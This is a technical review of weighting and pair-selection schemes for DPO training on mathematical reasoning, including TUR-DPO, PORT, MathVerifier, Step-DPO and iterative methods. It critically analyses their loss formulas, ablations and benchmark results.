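The sign of the offset is puzzling. Adding $\gamma\,\Delta r$ makes the gradient smaller when the chosen response has the higher reward. With $\gamma=1$ and $m=0$, the sigmoid factor is 0.27 if $\Delta r=1$ and 0.73 if $\Delta r=-1$. As printed, the loss therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the label and the reward disagree. Abas and colleagues intend the reward to steer the policy towards well-structured solutions. Their formula for the optimal policy does this, but the loss would have to subtract $\gamma\,\Delta r$ to have the same effect.

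The TUR-DPO experiments used two unnamed model families with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, each problem had four sampled solutions, which a language-model judge ranked with help from a verifier that checked arithmetic and contradictions. Each preference pair contained the top solution and a hard negative, a rejected solution with nearly the same probability under the reference policy. TUR-DPO reached 62.8% on GSM8K, compared with 58.7% for DPO, and 36.0% on a small MATH test, compared with 33.4%.

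They also removed individual components, which makes it possible to see how much the weight contributes.

| Version | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| DPO | 58.7 |
| Uncertainty weight only ($\gamma=0$) | 58.9 |
| Shaped reward only | 60.3 |
| Both | 62.8 |

On its own, the uncertainty weight added 0.2 points, which is negligible on a test of 1,319 problems. When added to the shaped reward, it raised the score by 2.5 points. The two components may help each other, for example if the weight limits the damage from unreliable graphs. The experiment does not support using the weight with ordinary DPO to improve accuracy, although it did slightly improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

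A test with deliberately wrong labels also points to the shaped reward as the more important component. When Abas and colleagues swapped the labels of 20% of the pairs, DPO's score fell from 58.7% to 47.6% and TUR-DPO's from 62.8% to 55.9%. The uncertainty weight cannot identify a swapped pair, because it averages over the two responses and so doesn't depend on their order. Subtracting the reward difference could help, since a swapped pair would usually have a negative $\Delta r$ and so a smaller gradient. The printed loss would make that gradient larger, so the result would be easier to understand if the printed sign were a mistake.

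TUR-DPO carries a risk of circularity because the same family of verifiers helps both to build the pairs and to weight them. If the verifier accepts an invalid step with high confidence, the flawed solution may become the chosen response, and the pair may also keep a high weight. The weighting then reinforces the verifier's error when it is meant to limit the effect of such errors.

Abas and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they built the pairs with only the language-model judge and kept the verifier for weighting. They report that this made the pairs noisier but preserved TUR-DPO's advantage. In the second, they built the pairs with the original verifier but did the weighting with an independent one, which used a different model and different data. They report that this caused a small shift in calibration that they could correct.

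These checks are sensible, but the paper describes their outcomes without giving scores, so a reader cannot tell whether the advantage shrank. Changing the verifier also cannot rule out mistakes that both verifiers share with the judge. Comparing the weights with independently checked labels would be more informative, because it would show whether low-weight pairs are wrong more often.

### Weights inside a response

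A pair weight applies to whole solutions, so it cannot weight a good step differently from a bad one in the same solution. In Beth's cookie problem, for example, DPO lowers the probability of all of sample 8, including its correct arithmetic.

Token weights address this by going inside the margin. Let $\delta_t$ be the contribution of position $t$ to the change in the log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses. The weighted margin and its gradient are

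$$m_w=\beta\sum_t w_t\,\delta_t,\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m_w)\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta\delta_t.$$

A pair weight changes the length of one pair's gradient but not its direction. Unequal token weights also change the direction, because they make some tokens contribute more than others. If all the token weights in a pair equal $w$, the result is the per-pair beta of Ma and colleagues, not an ordinary pair weight.

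In the earlier pair, $\beta=0.1$ and the total change in log-ratio is 6. If three equal segments contribute 4, 0 and 2 to that total, weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 reduce it to 5 and the margin from 0.6 to 0.5. The overall size of the gradient barely changes, but the last segment now has three times the weight of the first.

Token weights can also move the optimum when a pair weight would not. If 80% of the labels for a pair agree, DPO's optimal margin is 1.39, but token weighting fixes only the weighted margin at that value. With $\beta=0.1$ and weights of 0.5 on the first segment and 1.5 on the last, the policy could reach it by changing the log-ratio by 27.7 in the first segment alone or by 9.2 in the last alone. The implicit reward is also no longer proportional to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the derivation that connects DPO to the RLHF objective no longer applies.

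In *PORT*, by Zhu and colleagues, the token weights that minimise the bound on the error from wrong labels have the form

$$w_t\propto\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\delta_t\rVert\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the pair's label is wrong and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights respond. Tokens with large gradients in doubtful pairs have the lowest weights. Nobody knows $\eta$ in practice, and computing a separate gradient for each token would be expensive, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by their probability and subtracts the chosen token's percentile from that of the rejected token at the same position. If $\Delta_t$ is this difference, the weight is proportional to $e^{\rho\Delta_t}$.

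Zhu and colleagues treat a large positive difference as a sign of a wrong label, since the model then ranks the rejected token far above the chosen one. $\rho$ must be negative for the weight to suppress such positions. With $\rho=-1$, a rejected token at the 90th percentile and a chosen one at the 20th give a relative weight of 0.50, and swapping the two percentiles gives 2.01.

This scheme may suit noisy human preferences better than mathematics. An unlikely token in a correct solution may be a mistake in the label, but it may also be a step the model has yet to learn. PORT's experiments used dialogue and general instructions with several kinds of label noise. Zhu and colleagues report consistent improvements over methods that weight whole responses, but those datasets do not test whether the scheme preserves steps the model has yet to learn in correct solutions.

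Comparing tokens at the same position makes most sense while two solutions take the same steps. If the solutions begin with identical text, the shared tokens cancel in the DPO margin and don't affect its gradient, whatever their weights. Once the solutions diverge, the fortieth token may be part of a multiplication in one and part of the final answer in the other.

Alignment-Weighted DPO weights larger units, which are segments of an output. Segments are a more natural fit for reasoning, where a developer could separate the working from the final answer or treat each step as a unit. But an outcome verifier cannot supply useful segment weights by itself, since it doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Step labels from a process verifier could, but the weights would then depend on the accuracy of those labels.

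A developer can also target individual steps by choosing the pairs differently. Step-DPO builds pairs that share every step up to some point and then differ, so the shared steps cancel without any weights. Mohsin and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek-R1 8B, using labels from an automatically trained step scorer. Step-DPO raised the DeepMath score from 64.2% to 66.8%, and adding it after CU-DPO raised the score from 69.8% to 71.9%. They did not compare it with token or segment weights.

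### Where the schemes conflict

Some of these schemes would treat the same pair in opposite ways. The table shows three invented pairs, each from a problem with 16 sampled solutions. The assumed WPO factor for a human-written solution is half that for one of the model's own, and the assumed values of $\bar u$ in TUR-DPO are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.4 for the three pairs.

| Pair | WPO | Difficulty weight | TUR-DPO weight |
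|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 correct; both responses from the model | 1.0 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| 1 of 16 correct; both responses from the model | 1.0 | 1.94 | 0.6 |
| 0 of 16 correct; human-written solution chosen | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 |

The third pair gets the highest difficulty weight but the lowest weight in the other two schemes. Ma and colleagues would emphasise it because the model has the most to learn from it. WPO would discount it because the model would be unlikely to write the chosen solution. TUR-DPO would discount it because hard problems tend to produce unstable graphs, and Abas and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems are also more likely to have wrong labels. Multiplying all three weights would largely cancel the difficulty weight.

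The schemes also differ in how they treat rejected responses to which the model assigns high probability. WPO gives them more weight because they are mistakes the model would make. PORT reduces the weight of positions where the rejected token is much more likely than the chosen one, because the label may be wrong. The policy's probabilities alone don't show whether the response is a mistake or the label is wrong. If the labels come from an answer checker that is nearly always correct, a high-probability rejected response is probably a real mistake and worth correcting. Reducing the weight, as PORT does, is more reasonable when the labels come from a fallible judge.

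Graded scores raise a similar conflict. For route planning, Zhang and colleagues weight pairs by their difference in reward, which favours those with a large gap in quality. The second phase of CU-DPO instead includes many pairs with a gap below 0.15, so that the model learns finer distinctions. Close pairs may carry more specific information about what to fix, but a small error by the judge can reverse their order.

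### How much comes from the choice of pairs?

In a rough comparison based on Zhou and colleagues' results, changing the pairs helped more than weighting them. Switching Mistral from other models' responses to the mixed dataset raised DPO's AlpacaEval score by 17.3 points, while adding WPO raised it by about 4 points on either dataset. For Llama-3, changing the data raised the score by 16.0 points, and adding the weights raised it by 5.6 or 1.6, depending on the dataset. The mixed dataset also had stronger responses and different labels, so the larger gain doesn't come only from using the model's own samples.

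Few experiments measure the effect of weighting alone. WPO and DPO are compared on the same pairs within each data setting, but the total size of the loss differs. Ma and colleagues also appear to keep the pairs fixed, but they test a per-pair beta. The cleanest test of a true pair weight on a reasoning task is the ablation by Abas and colleagues with $\gamma=0$, where the gain was 0.2 points. CU-DPO's main results cannot separate the effect of graded scores from that of the new pairs.

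Randomly shuffling the weights among the pairs would be a useful control. It preserves the average weight and the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ but breaks the link between each pair and its weight. If a scheme still beats plain DPO after shuffling, its gain comes from something other than emphasising the right pairs. Abas and colleagues recommend randomised weights as a diagnostic but don't report trying them.

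## What happened when a mathematics verifier set the weights?

MathVerifier is a lightweight program that checks worked solutions to mathematics problems for errors. In an experiment published in December 2025 and revised in April 2026, its developers used it to choose preference pairs for DPO and to set a weight that multiplies each pair's loss. On both GSM8K and MATH, the resulting models beat models trained with DPO on random, equally weighted pairs. But the better models had different pairs as well as different weights, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the weights contributed.

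### From 600,000 solutions to 10,000 pairs

MathVerifier scores each solution for six kinds of error instead of giving a single pass-or-fail verdict. It looks for faults such as missing steps, redundant steps, steps in the wrong order, reversed logic, misused symbols and drift from the meaning of the problem. It combines the scores into two totals, called wrongness and absurdity. Wrongness is a weighted sum, so one serious fault can count as much as several small ones. The developers based the six scores and the method of combining them on error analysis and test cases, and they say that no formal theory supports these choices.

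The candidates were about 600,000 worked solutions in the style of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The developers discarded easy and uninformative cases, then looked for hard negatives. These were solutions that the model was confident in and that were close to a good solution in their final answer or their steps, but in which MathVerifier found a substantial error. For the chosen response, the developers used a correct and coherent solution or, more loosely, one that MathVerifier rated clearly better.

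In Beth's cookie problem, sample 6 would still work as a rejected response under these rules, but sample 5, the lucky guess, would be a poor choice for the chosen response.

About 10,000 pairs survived. They contain at most 20,000 different solutions, so the filter dropped at least 29 of every 30.

### One weight from start to finish

The raw weight of a pair rises with wrongness $W$, with the model's lack of confidence, and with perplexity $P$. Confidence $c$ is an estimate between 0 and 1, such as the calibrated probability of the final answer. Perplexity measures how surprising the solution is to the base model. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 5 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.2. The developers use a factor of 100 to bring perplexity onto a scale similar to that of the other terms. If the three terms count equally, the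 raw weight is

$$w_{\text{raw}}=W+(1-c)+\frac{P}{100}.$$

Three adjustments follow. The developers divide each raw weight by the average in its batch, so that the new average is 1. They then pull the result towards 1,

$$w_{\text{eff}}=1+0.3\,(w_{\text{norm}}-1),$$

and finally clip it to the range from 0.5 to 2.

One of the paper's examples is a problem about a discount on notebooks, with a wrongness of about 0.37. The table shows the calculation for two assumed levels of confidence, with the perplexity assumed to be 5 and the average raw weight in the batch assumed to be 0.5.

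| Step | Confidence 0.8 | Confidence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.37 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.62 | 0.37 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 1.02 |
| Divided by the batch average | 1.24 | 2.04 |
| Pulled towards 1 | 1 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 1.07 | 1 + 0.3 × 1.04 = 1.31 |
| Clipped to 0.5–2 | 1.07 | 1.31 |

At a confidence of 0.8, the pair gets 7% more weight than average. In the earlier calculation for a single pair, the extra weight raises the margin by at most 7%, and by only about 0.07 once the margin is large.

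The lower clip never takes effect. Raw weights can't be negative, so the normalised weight is at least 0 and the interpolated weight is at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The upper clip takes effect only if the normalised weight exceeds 1 + 1/0.3, or about 4.3. With a batch average of 0.5, the raw weight would have to be about 2.2. To reach that, wrongness would have to be about three times its value in the notebook example, even if the model had no confidence in the solution. The 0.7 minimum and the 4.3 threshold depend only on the interpolation, not on the coefficients in the raw weight.

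The final weights therefore vary little. If the normalised weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, interpolation reduces it to 0.15, and the effective sample size is still about 98% of the number of pairs. The weighting adds almost no noise to the gradient, but it also barely changes how much each pair influences training. Filtering has a much larger effect because it gives most of the pool a weight of zero.

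Perplexity probably matters least of the three terms. It would have to be 37 to add as much as wrongness does in the notebook example. That means a typical token probability below 3%, which is unlikely for solutions selected because the model was confident in them.

### The scores

The developers tested three models with 1.5 billion parameters: the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, their fine-tuned version of it, and the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. They fine-tuned their version on MetaMathQA, a set of worked solutions to problems adapted from GSM8K and MATH.

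The baseline, random DPO, used randomly selected pairs in which one response had a correct final answer and the other did not, all with a weight of 1. It used the same number of training steps, batch size, learning rate and other optimisation settings as the weighted runs. At test time, each model always picked its most likely next token, and a script compared its final answer with the stored one.

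| Starting model | MATH before DPO | MATH, random DPO | MATH, weighted hard negatives | GSM8K before DPO | GSM8K, random DPO | GSM8K, weighted hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Fine-tuned on MetaMathQA | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

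Random DPO lowered MATH scores by 0.8 to 1.1 points but raised GSM8K scores by 0.6 to 0.8. The weighted version raised MATH scores by 1.5 to 1.9 points and GSM8K scores by 2.3 to 3.8. These gains are useful, but fine-tuning on MetaMathQA had already raised the general-purpose model's MATH score by 9.9 points.

In their discussion, the developers write that random DPO slightly improved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, but their table shows a fall from 55.3% to 54.5%. If the discussion is right, random pairs harmed only two of the three models on MATH, and the weighted version's advantage on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is smaller than the 2.7 points in the table.

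Each score is an average over training runs, five for random DPO and three for the weighted version. The developers don't report how much the runs varied, which makes the smallest advantage, 1.6 points on GSM8K, hard to judge. All six comparisons favour the weighted version, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparisons are not independent, because they share test questions and a method for building the pairs.

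Noise in the evaluation is probably a smaller concern. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a set of only 30 competition problems. The test sets of GSM8K and MATH are far larger, and always picking the most likely token removes the randomness of sampling. Results can still differ between training runs, and the finite number of questions leaves an error of about 1.2 points on a GSM8K score of 74%.

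### Selection and weighting changed together

Besides the weights, the weighted version differed from random DPO in three ways. The filter changed the mix of problems by removing easy and uninformative ones. The rejected responses became hard negatives. The chosen responses also had to satisfy MathVerifier, whereas random DPO required only a correct final answer, which can come from flawed reasoning. When human experts audited verifier-accepted responses in *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), they judged 28% to 49% to be false positives, depending on how many attempts the problem had needed. Any of these three differences could account for some or all of the gain.

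The developers say that, with the other settings fixed, any difference in scores must come from how they selected and weighted the data. That is a fair claim about the combined effect. They also suggest that the main benefit comes from focusing on hard negatives, which is plausible given how mild the weights are. But they didn't train on the hard negatives with equal weights, so they can't rule out a contribution from the weights or from the higher quality of the chosen responses.

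Their other evidence doesn't settle this. The weighted version reached a slightly lower training loss, which they describe as consistent with its higher accuracy. But the two losses cover different pairs, and a lower loss may only mean that the selected pairs were easier to separate. They also show that the selected pairs have a different distribution of MathVerifier scores, which confirms that the filter worked as designed but doesn't show that those pairs are better for training.

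Selection also conflicts with weighting, because a solution is more likely to qualify as a hard negative if the model is confident in it, but that confidence lowers its weight. In the notebook calculation, lowering the confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the final weight from 1.07 to 1.31. The perplexity term has the same bias because text the model assigns high probability has low perplexity. Among plausible mistakes, those the model is less confident in may be easier to correct, which would justify this combination, but the experiment doesn't test this. If pairs containing confident errors are the most valuable, a weight that increased with confidence might work better.

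It is also unclear which model wrote the solutions. The developers describe the pool as DeepSeek-R1-style solutions derived from an existing dataset, numina-deepseek-r1-qwen-7b, but when they describe the experiment, they say they sampled several solutions to each problem from their own fine-tuned 1.5B model. The data are off-policy for all three models if the first description is correct, whereas under the second they are on-policy for the fine-tuned model, at least at the start of training, and off-policy for the other two. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which description is correct, because the source of the responses can affect DPO more than weighting does.

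Similarly, the developers say that every model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, but their table lists three starting models. The table is probably more reliable, because each gain in it is relative to the starting model in the same block.

The developers call many of their design choices heuristic and don't claim that their weights are better than simpler alternatives. They also acknowledge that they tested only 1.5B models on a small set of benchmarks and trained entirely offline. MathVerifier scored the pool once, and neither the pool nor the verifier was updated as the policy improved. They propose testing larger models, adding an online stage, and deriving the weights from a formal criterion such as expected policy improvement.

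### Evidence from weighting the same pairs

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested pair weights more cleanly in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* by training on the same pairs with and without weights. The model solves each problem eight times. A response with the most common answer is chosen and one with the least common is rejected, so the method doesn't need stored answers. The weight is the difference in votes divided by the number of samples, so a pair with six votes against one has a weight of 5/8. They kept a problem only if the most common answer had enough votes, which in the first round meant at least half.

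They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model for two rounds. The table gives its accuracy with one answer per problem and with a majority vote over eight answers.

| Test and round | Single answer, equal weights | Single answer, vote weights | Majority vote, equal weights | Majority vote, vote weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, round 1 | 58.53 | 61.03 | 69.07 | 71.49 |
| GSM8K, round 2 | 62.62 | 63.91 | 69.90 | 71.11 |
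| MATH, round 1 | 15.92 | 17.36 | 25.34 | 25.70 |
| MATH, round 2 | 18.74 | 19.72 | 25.58 | 24.58 |

Weighting the examples raised single-answer scores in every comparison, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. With majority voting, the weighted loss scored a point lower than the unweighted loss in the second round on MATH, although Prasad and colleagues say it did better in all cases.

This is better evidence that pair weights can help on mathematics, but it supports a different use of them. The weight discounts pairs where the most common answer has only a small lead in votes, because a small lead is a sign that the label may be wrong. When Prasad and colleagues had stored answers and could check the labels, they set every weight to 1. MathVerifier instead gives some errors more weight than others, in pairs that have already passed a check.

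The comparison also has a flaw. Vote weights never exceed 1, so the weighted runs had a smaller total loss than the runs with equal weights. A tied vote gives a pair zero weight, which removes it from training, while equal weighting gives it full influence. Some of the gain could therefore come from smaller steps or from dropping ties.

Ma and colleagues' work on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct is the closest comparison in model size, although their difficulty weights act as a per-pair beta and probably varied more than MathVerifier's interpolated weights. Their weights brought a small gain on MATH-500, along with a slight fall on GSM8K, from 64.74% to 64.59%.

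Rao and colleagues provide some evidence on using hard negatives without weights. Their method, PACE, draws two solutions to each problem. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of the failed attempts and the correct answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. To check this solution, PACE removes its final answer and tests whether the model can recover it from the remaining steps. If it can, the corrected solution becomes the chosen response and the failed attempt the rejected one, so the two often differ only from the point of the error onward.

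On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PACE averaged 22.2% over five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary iterative DPO averaged 21.7% with two samples per problem and 20.7% with 16, while the untrained model scored 17.9%. The two-sample comparison is the most informative because both methods use the same kind of ordinary pair and PACE adds corrected pairs. PACE's average is half a point higher, but each average has a reported variation of 0.5, so the benefit could be small or zero. PACE also changes the chosen responses, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of hard negatives either.

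### Four arms that would isolate the weights

The missing experiment is a two-by-two design that varies the pairs and the weights separately. The developers of MathVerifier have already run two of the four arms. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, the known and missing scores are:

| | Equal weights | MathVerifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | A: 54.5 | B: not run |
| Hard-negative pairs | C: not run | D: 57.2 |

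The 2.7-point difference between A and D is the sum of two effects:

$$D-A=(C-A)+(D-C).$$

The first is the effect of the new pairs, and the second is the effect of weighting them. The weights would add nothing if C scored 57.2%, and would account for the whole gain if it scored 54.5%. If C scored above 57.2%, the weights would be harmful.

Arm B tests whether weighting can partly replace filtering. Random pairs include many uninformative ones, so weighting has more to correct. If B beats A but D only matches C, weighting is useful on unfiltered data and redundant after filtering. The difference $(D-C)-(B-A)$ measures how much the effect of weighting depends on whether the pairs are filtered.

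All four arms should start from the same checkpoint and use the same number of pairs, training steps and random seeds. Their candidate solutions should all come from one clearly identified model. A and B should use the same pairs in the same order, and so should C and D. After clipping, the weights should average 1 in every batch. A fifth arm could serve as the shuffled-weights control, using D's pairs and weights.

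If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, eight seeds per arm would give about an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two arms at the 5% significance level. Detecting a half-point difference with the same probability would take about 31 seeds per arm. The developers report that one run takes about four hours on a single RTX 5090 graphics card, so four arms with eight seeds each would take 128 hours, or less than six days, for one model.

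In this design, $C-A$ would still combine the effects of better chosen responses and harder rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses of C would help to separate them. Supervised fine-tuning is also competitive with DPO at this scale. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, it scored 25.4% on the 500 MATH problems and 65.42% on GSM8K, slightly above unweighted DPO on both.

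## When does DPO on verified answers improve reasoning?

Without pair weights, DPO on verified answers has produced much larger gains than those in the MathVerifier experiment. In 2024, Pang and colleagues raised the GSM8K score of Llama-2-70B-Chat from 55.6% to 81.6%. The score is now dated, but their controls still help explain when this kind of training works.

### Training on new pairs each round

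Their method, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, repeats the standard recipe, with 30 solutions and 10 pairs per problem on GSM8K. The trained model then writes the solutions for the next round and also becomes the new reference policy. The loss includes an NLL term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. (Without it, the first round reached 61.8% instead of 73.1%.)

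Pang and colleagues ran four rounds on GSM8K. They ran three each on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the chosen solutions only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | not run | not run |
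| Majority vote over 32 samples, starting model | 70.7 | 82.9 | 18.8 |
| Majority vote over 32 samples, last round | 88.7 | 87.9 | 29.1 |

The second row shows how much the rejected solutions helped. Training on pairs beat supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen solutions by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.9 on MATH. Over the four GSM8K rounds, the gain per round fell from 17.5 points to 4.9, 3.1 and then 0.5. Pang and colleagues suggest that reusing the same problems every round limits how much the model can learn.

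To test whether a second round helps only by supplying more data, Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in the first round to 20 per problem. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points, to 74.8%, while adding a second ordinary round instead raised it by 4.9 points, to 78.0%.

The remaining 3.2 points may not all come from fresher solutions. A second round also allows more training and resets the reference policy, which returns every margin to zero and gives every pair the full gradient factor of 0.5 again. Each round could last at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 80,000 pairs. If the same limit applied to the control, it couldn't get through its 110,000 to 120,000 pairs even once, while the two ordinary rounds could take 10,000 steps in total. A second round on the old pairs with a new reference would separate the effect of fresher solutions from the effects of the reset and the extra training.

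### Models that use tools

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to models that can run Python. The model reasons, writes code and receives the interpreter's output, for up to six turns. This output becomes part of the solution's text, but the model didn't write it, so it isn't obvious whether DPO should train on it.

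The original DPO derivation can be repeated turn by turn to settle this. Let $s_h$ be everything written before turn $h$, let $a_h$ be what the model writes in that turn, and let $u$ be the verdict on the final answer. In the last turn $H$, the value of the model's text is $Q_H=u$. In earlier turns, $Q_h$ is the expected value of the situation after the interpreter replies, $\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})]$. The optimal policy at each turn has the familiar form

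$$\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)\,e^{(Q_h-V_h(s_h))/\beta},\qquad V_h(s_h)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_h)\,e^{Q_h(s_h,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $V_h$ has the role that $\beta\log Z$ had for a single response. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}=Q_h-V_h(s_h).$$

Most programs of this kind return the same output every time, so $Q_h=V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ in every turn but the last. When we add up the turns, the intermediate values cancel:

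$$\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}=u-V_1(x).$$

The term $V_1(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two solutions to the same problem. The correct margin is therefore the usual one, computed only on the tokens that the model wrote. This margin is no longer correct if the replies are random, as they are when a person or another model answers. Each turn then leaves a term $V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})]$, which measures how much better or worse the reply was than expected, and the simple loss no longer has the right optimum.

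Xiong and colleagues tested four models that had already been fine-tuned to solve problems with Python. They split 60,000 training problems into three sets, one for each round, and made one pair per problem where they could. They discarded accepted solutions in which the model had ignored an error in its code and still given the right answer, because this suggested it had memorised the answer. The table gives scores on GSM8K and then MATH.

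| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on accepted solutions | DPO, including tool output | DPO, model's tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

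Leaving out the tool output raised scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points in all eight comparisons. The full method also beat fine-tuning on accepted solutions in every case, by 1.7 to 4.7 points, so rejected solutions were useful even to models with extensive prior supervised training.

Gemma-1.1 improved in every round, reaching 81.5%, 82.5% and then 83.9% on GSM8K. When Xiong and colleagues kept the original model as the reference throughout, the final score was 79.9%. Both versions use the same reference in the first round, so the later rounds with a fixed reference seem to have undone part of the first round's gain. This makes it more likely that resetting the reference also contributed to the second-round gain that Pang and colleagues found.

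The number of samples per problem mattered up to a point:

| Samples per problem | Problems covered in round 1 | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| 12 | 83% | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 30 | 92.5% | 83.9 | 51.2 |

In the first round, 47% of the sampled solutions were correct. If every problem had that solve rate, about 97% of problems would have both a correct and an incorrect solution among six samples. Only 60% did, so solve rates varied widely, with many problems close to 0 or 1. Drawing more samples mainly adds those problems. Going from 12 samples to 30 brought in almost a tenth of the training set for very little gain.

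Training raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed much more than it extended the range of problems the model could solve. When Xiong and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of $n$ attempts was correct, the trained and untrained models performed similarly for $n$ above 16. They conclude that training draws out knowledge the model already has. Training is still useful to someone who wants one reliable answer, but this result suggests that a good starting model is essential.

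### Pairs that share their first steps

Step-DPO avoids penalising the correct steps in a rejected solution. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, the method treats the steps before the first error as part of the prompt. If the error is in step $k$, the margin compares only a correct version of that step with the incorrect one:

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^+\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^+\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^-\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^-\mid x,s_{<k})}.$$

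In sample 6 for Beth's cookie problem, the count of 8 dozen cookies is correct, but the next step is 8 × 12 = 98. A Step-DPO pair would keep "8 dozen" in the prompt, with "8 × 12 = 96" as the preferred next step and "8 × 12 = 98" as the rejected one.

The main difficulty is finding the step where the reasoning goes wrong. Step-DPO can use a strong model such as GPT-4 to identify the first error, then sample from the preceding steps until it finds a correct continuation. Mohsin and colleagues instead located errors with Math-Shepherd, an automatically trained process verifier.

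Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, create errors instead of searching for them. They take a correct solution, choose a step, and have the model continue from there at a high temperature until it produces a wrong solution. The two solutions therefore diverge at a known step, although the first mistake may come a little later. Lu and colleagues report consistent improvements over ordinary DPO on three fine-tuned models, both for solutions in words and for those that include code.

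Tree-based methods try several next steps at many points in a solution. They estimate each step's value from the final answers it leads to, then pair a high-value step with a low-value one that follows the same text. Microsoft applied a similar idea to single tokens when training Phi-4. It looked for pivotal tokens, which sharply change the estimated chance of a correct answer, and built each pair from two alternative tokens at that point.

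These estimates can be noisy. Suppose one step leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and we estimate each rate from eight continuations. The worse step will score higher about 14% of the time, and they will tie another 14% of the time. A developer can require a large difference before making a pair, but this discards many of the smaller errors that step-level training is meant to find.

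The measured gains from Step-DPO are modest. In Mohsin and colleagues' experiments, it scored 1.5 points above ordinary DPO on 150 problems, which is well within the sampling error. *DiffCoT* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on problems from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2024 and tested it on AIME 2025. Step-DPO raised the strictest measure of accuracy from 5.5% to 10.0%, a gain of between one and two problems out of 30.

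*Step-KTO* (2025) found that Step-DPO improved little after its first round and finished at 56.8% on MATH-500. Step-KTO, which combines verdicts on individual steps with a verdict on the final answer, reached 59.4%. All three papers used Step-DPO as a baseline, so they may have tuned it less carefully than their own methods. They also located the steps differently, and a poor step verifier could make the approach look weak.

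### Learning to solve and learning to check

DPO can also teach a model to judge answers. *Forward versus Backward* (Nikazad and Ramanujan, 2026) compared this with training on solutions. Both approaches used solutions to 2,000 GSM8K problems generated by Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, in separate runs. In the forward run, the model learned to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. In the backward run, it received a problem and a proposed answer, and learned to prefer a response with the right verdict to one with the wrong verdict.

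At test time, each model solved a problem and then judged its own answer. The counts below follow from the reported percentages.

| | Problems solved | Wrong answers it flagged | Correct answers it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 291 of 350 (83.1%) | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) |
| Forward pairs | 303 of 350 (86.6%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) |
| Backward pairs | 209 of 250 (83.6%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

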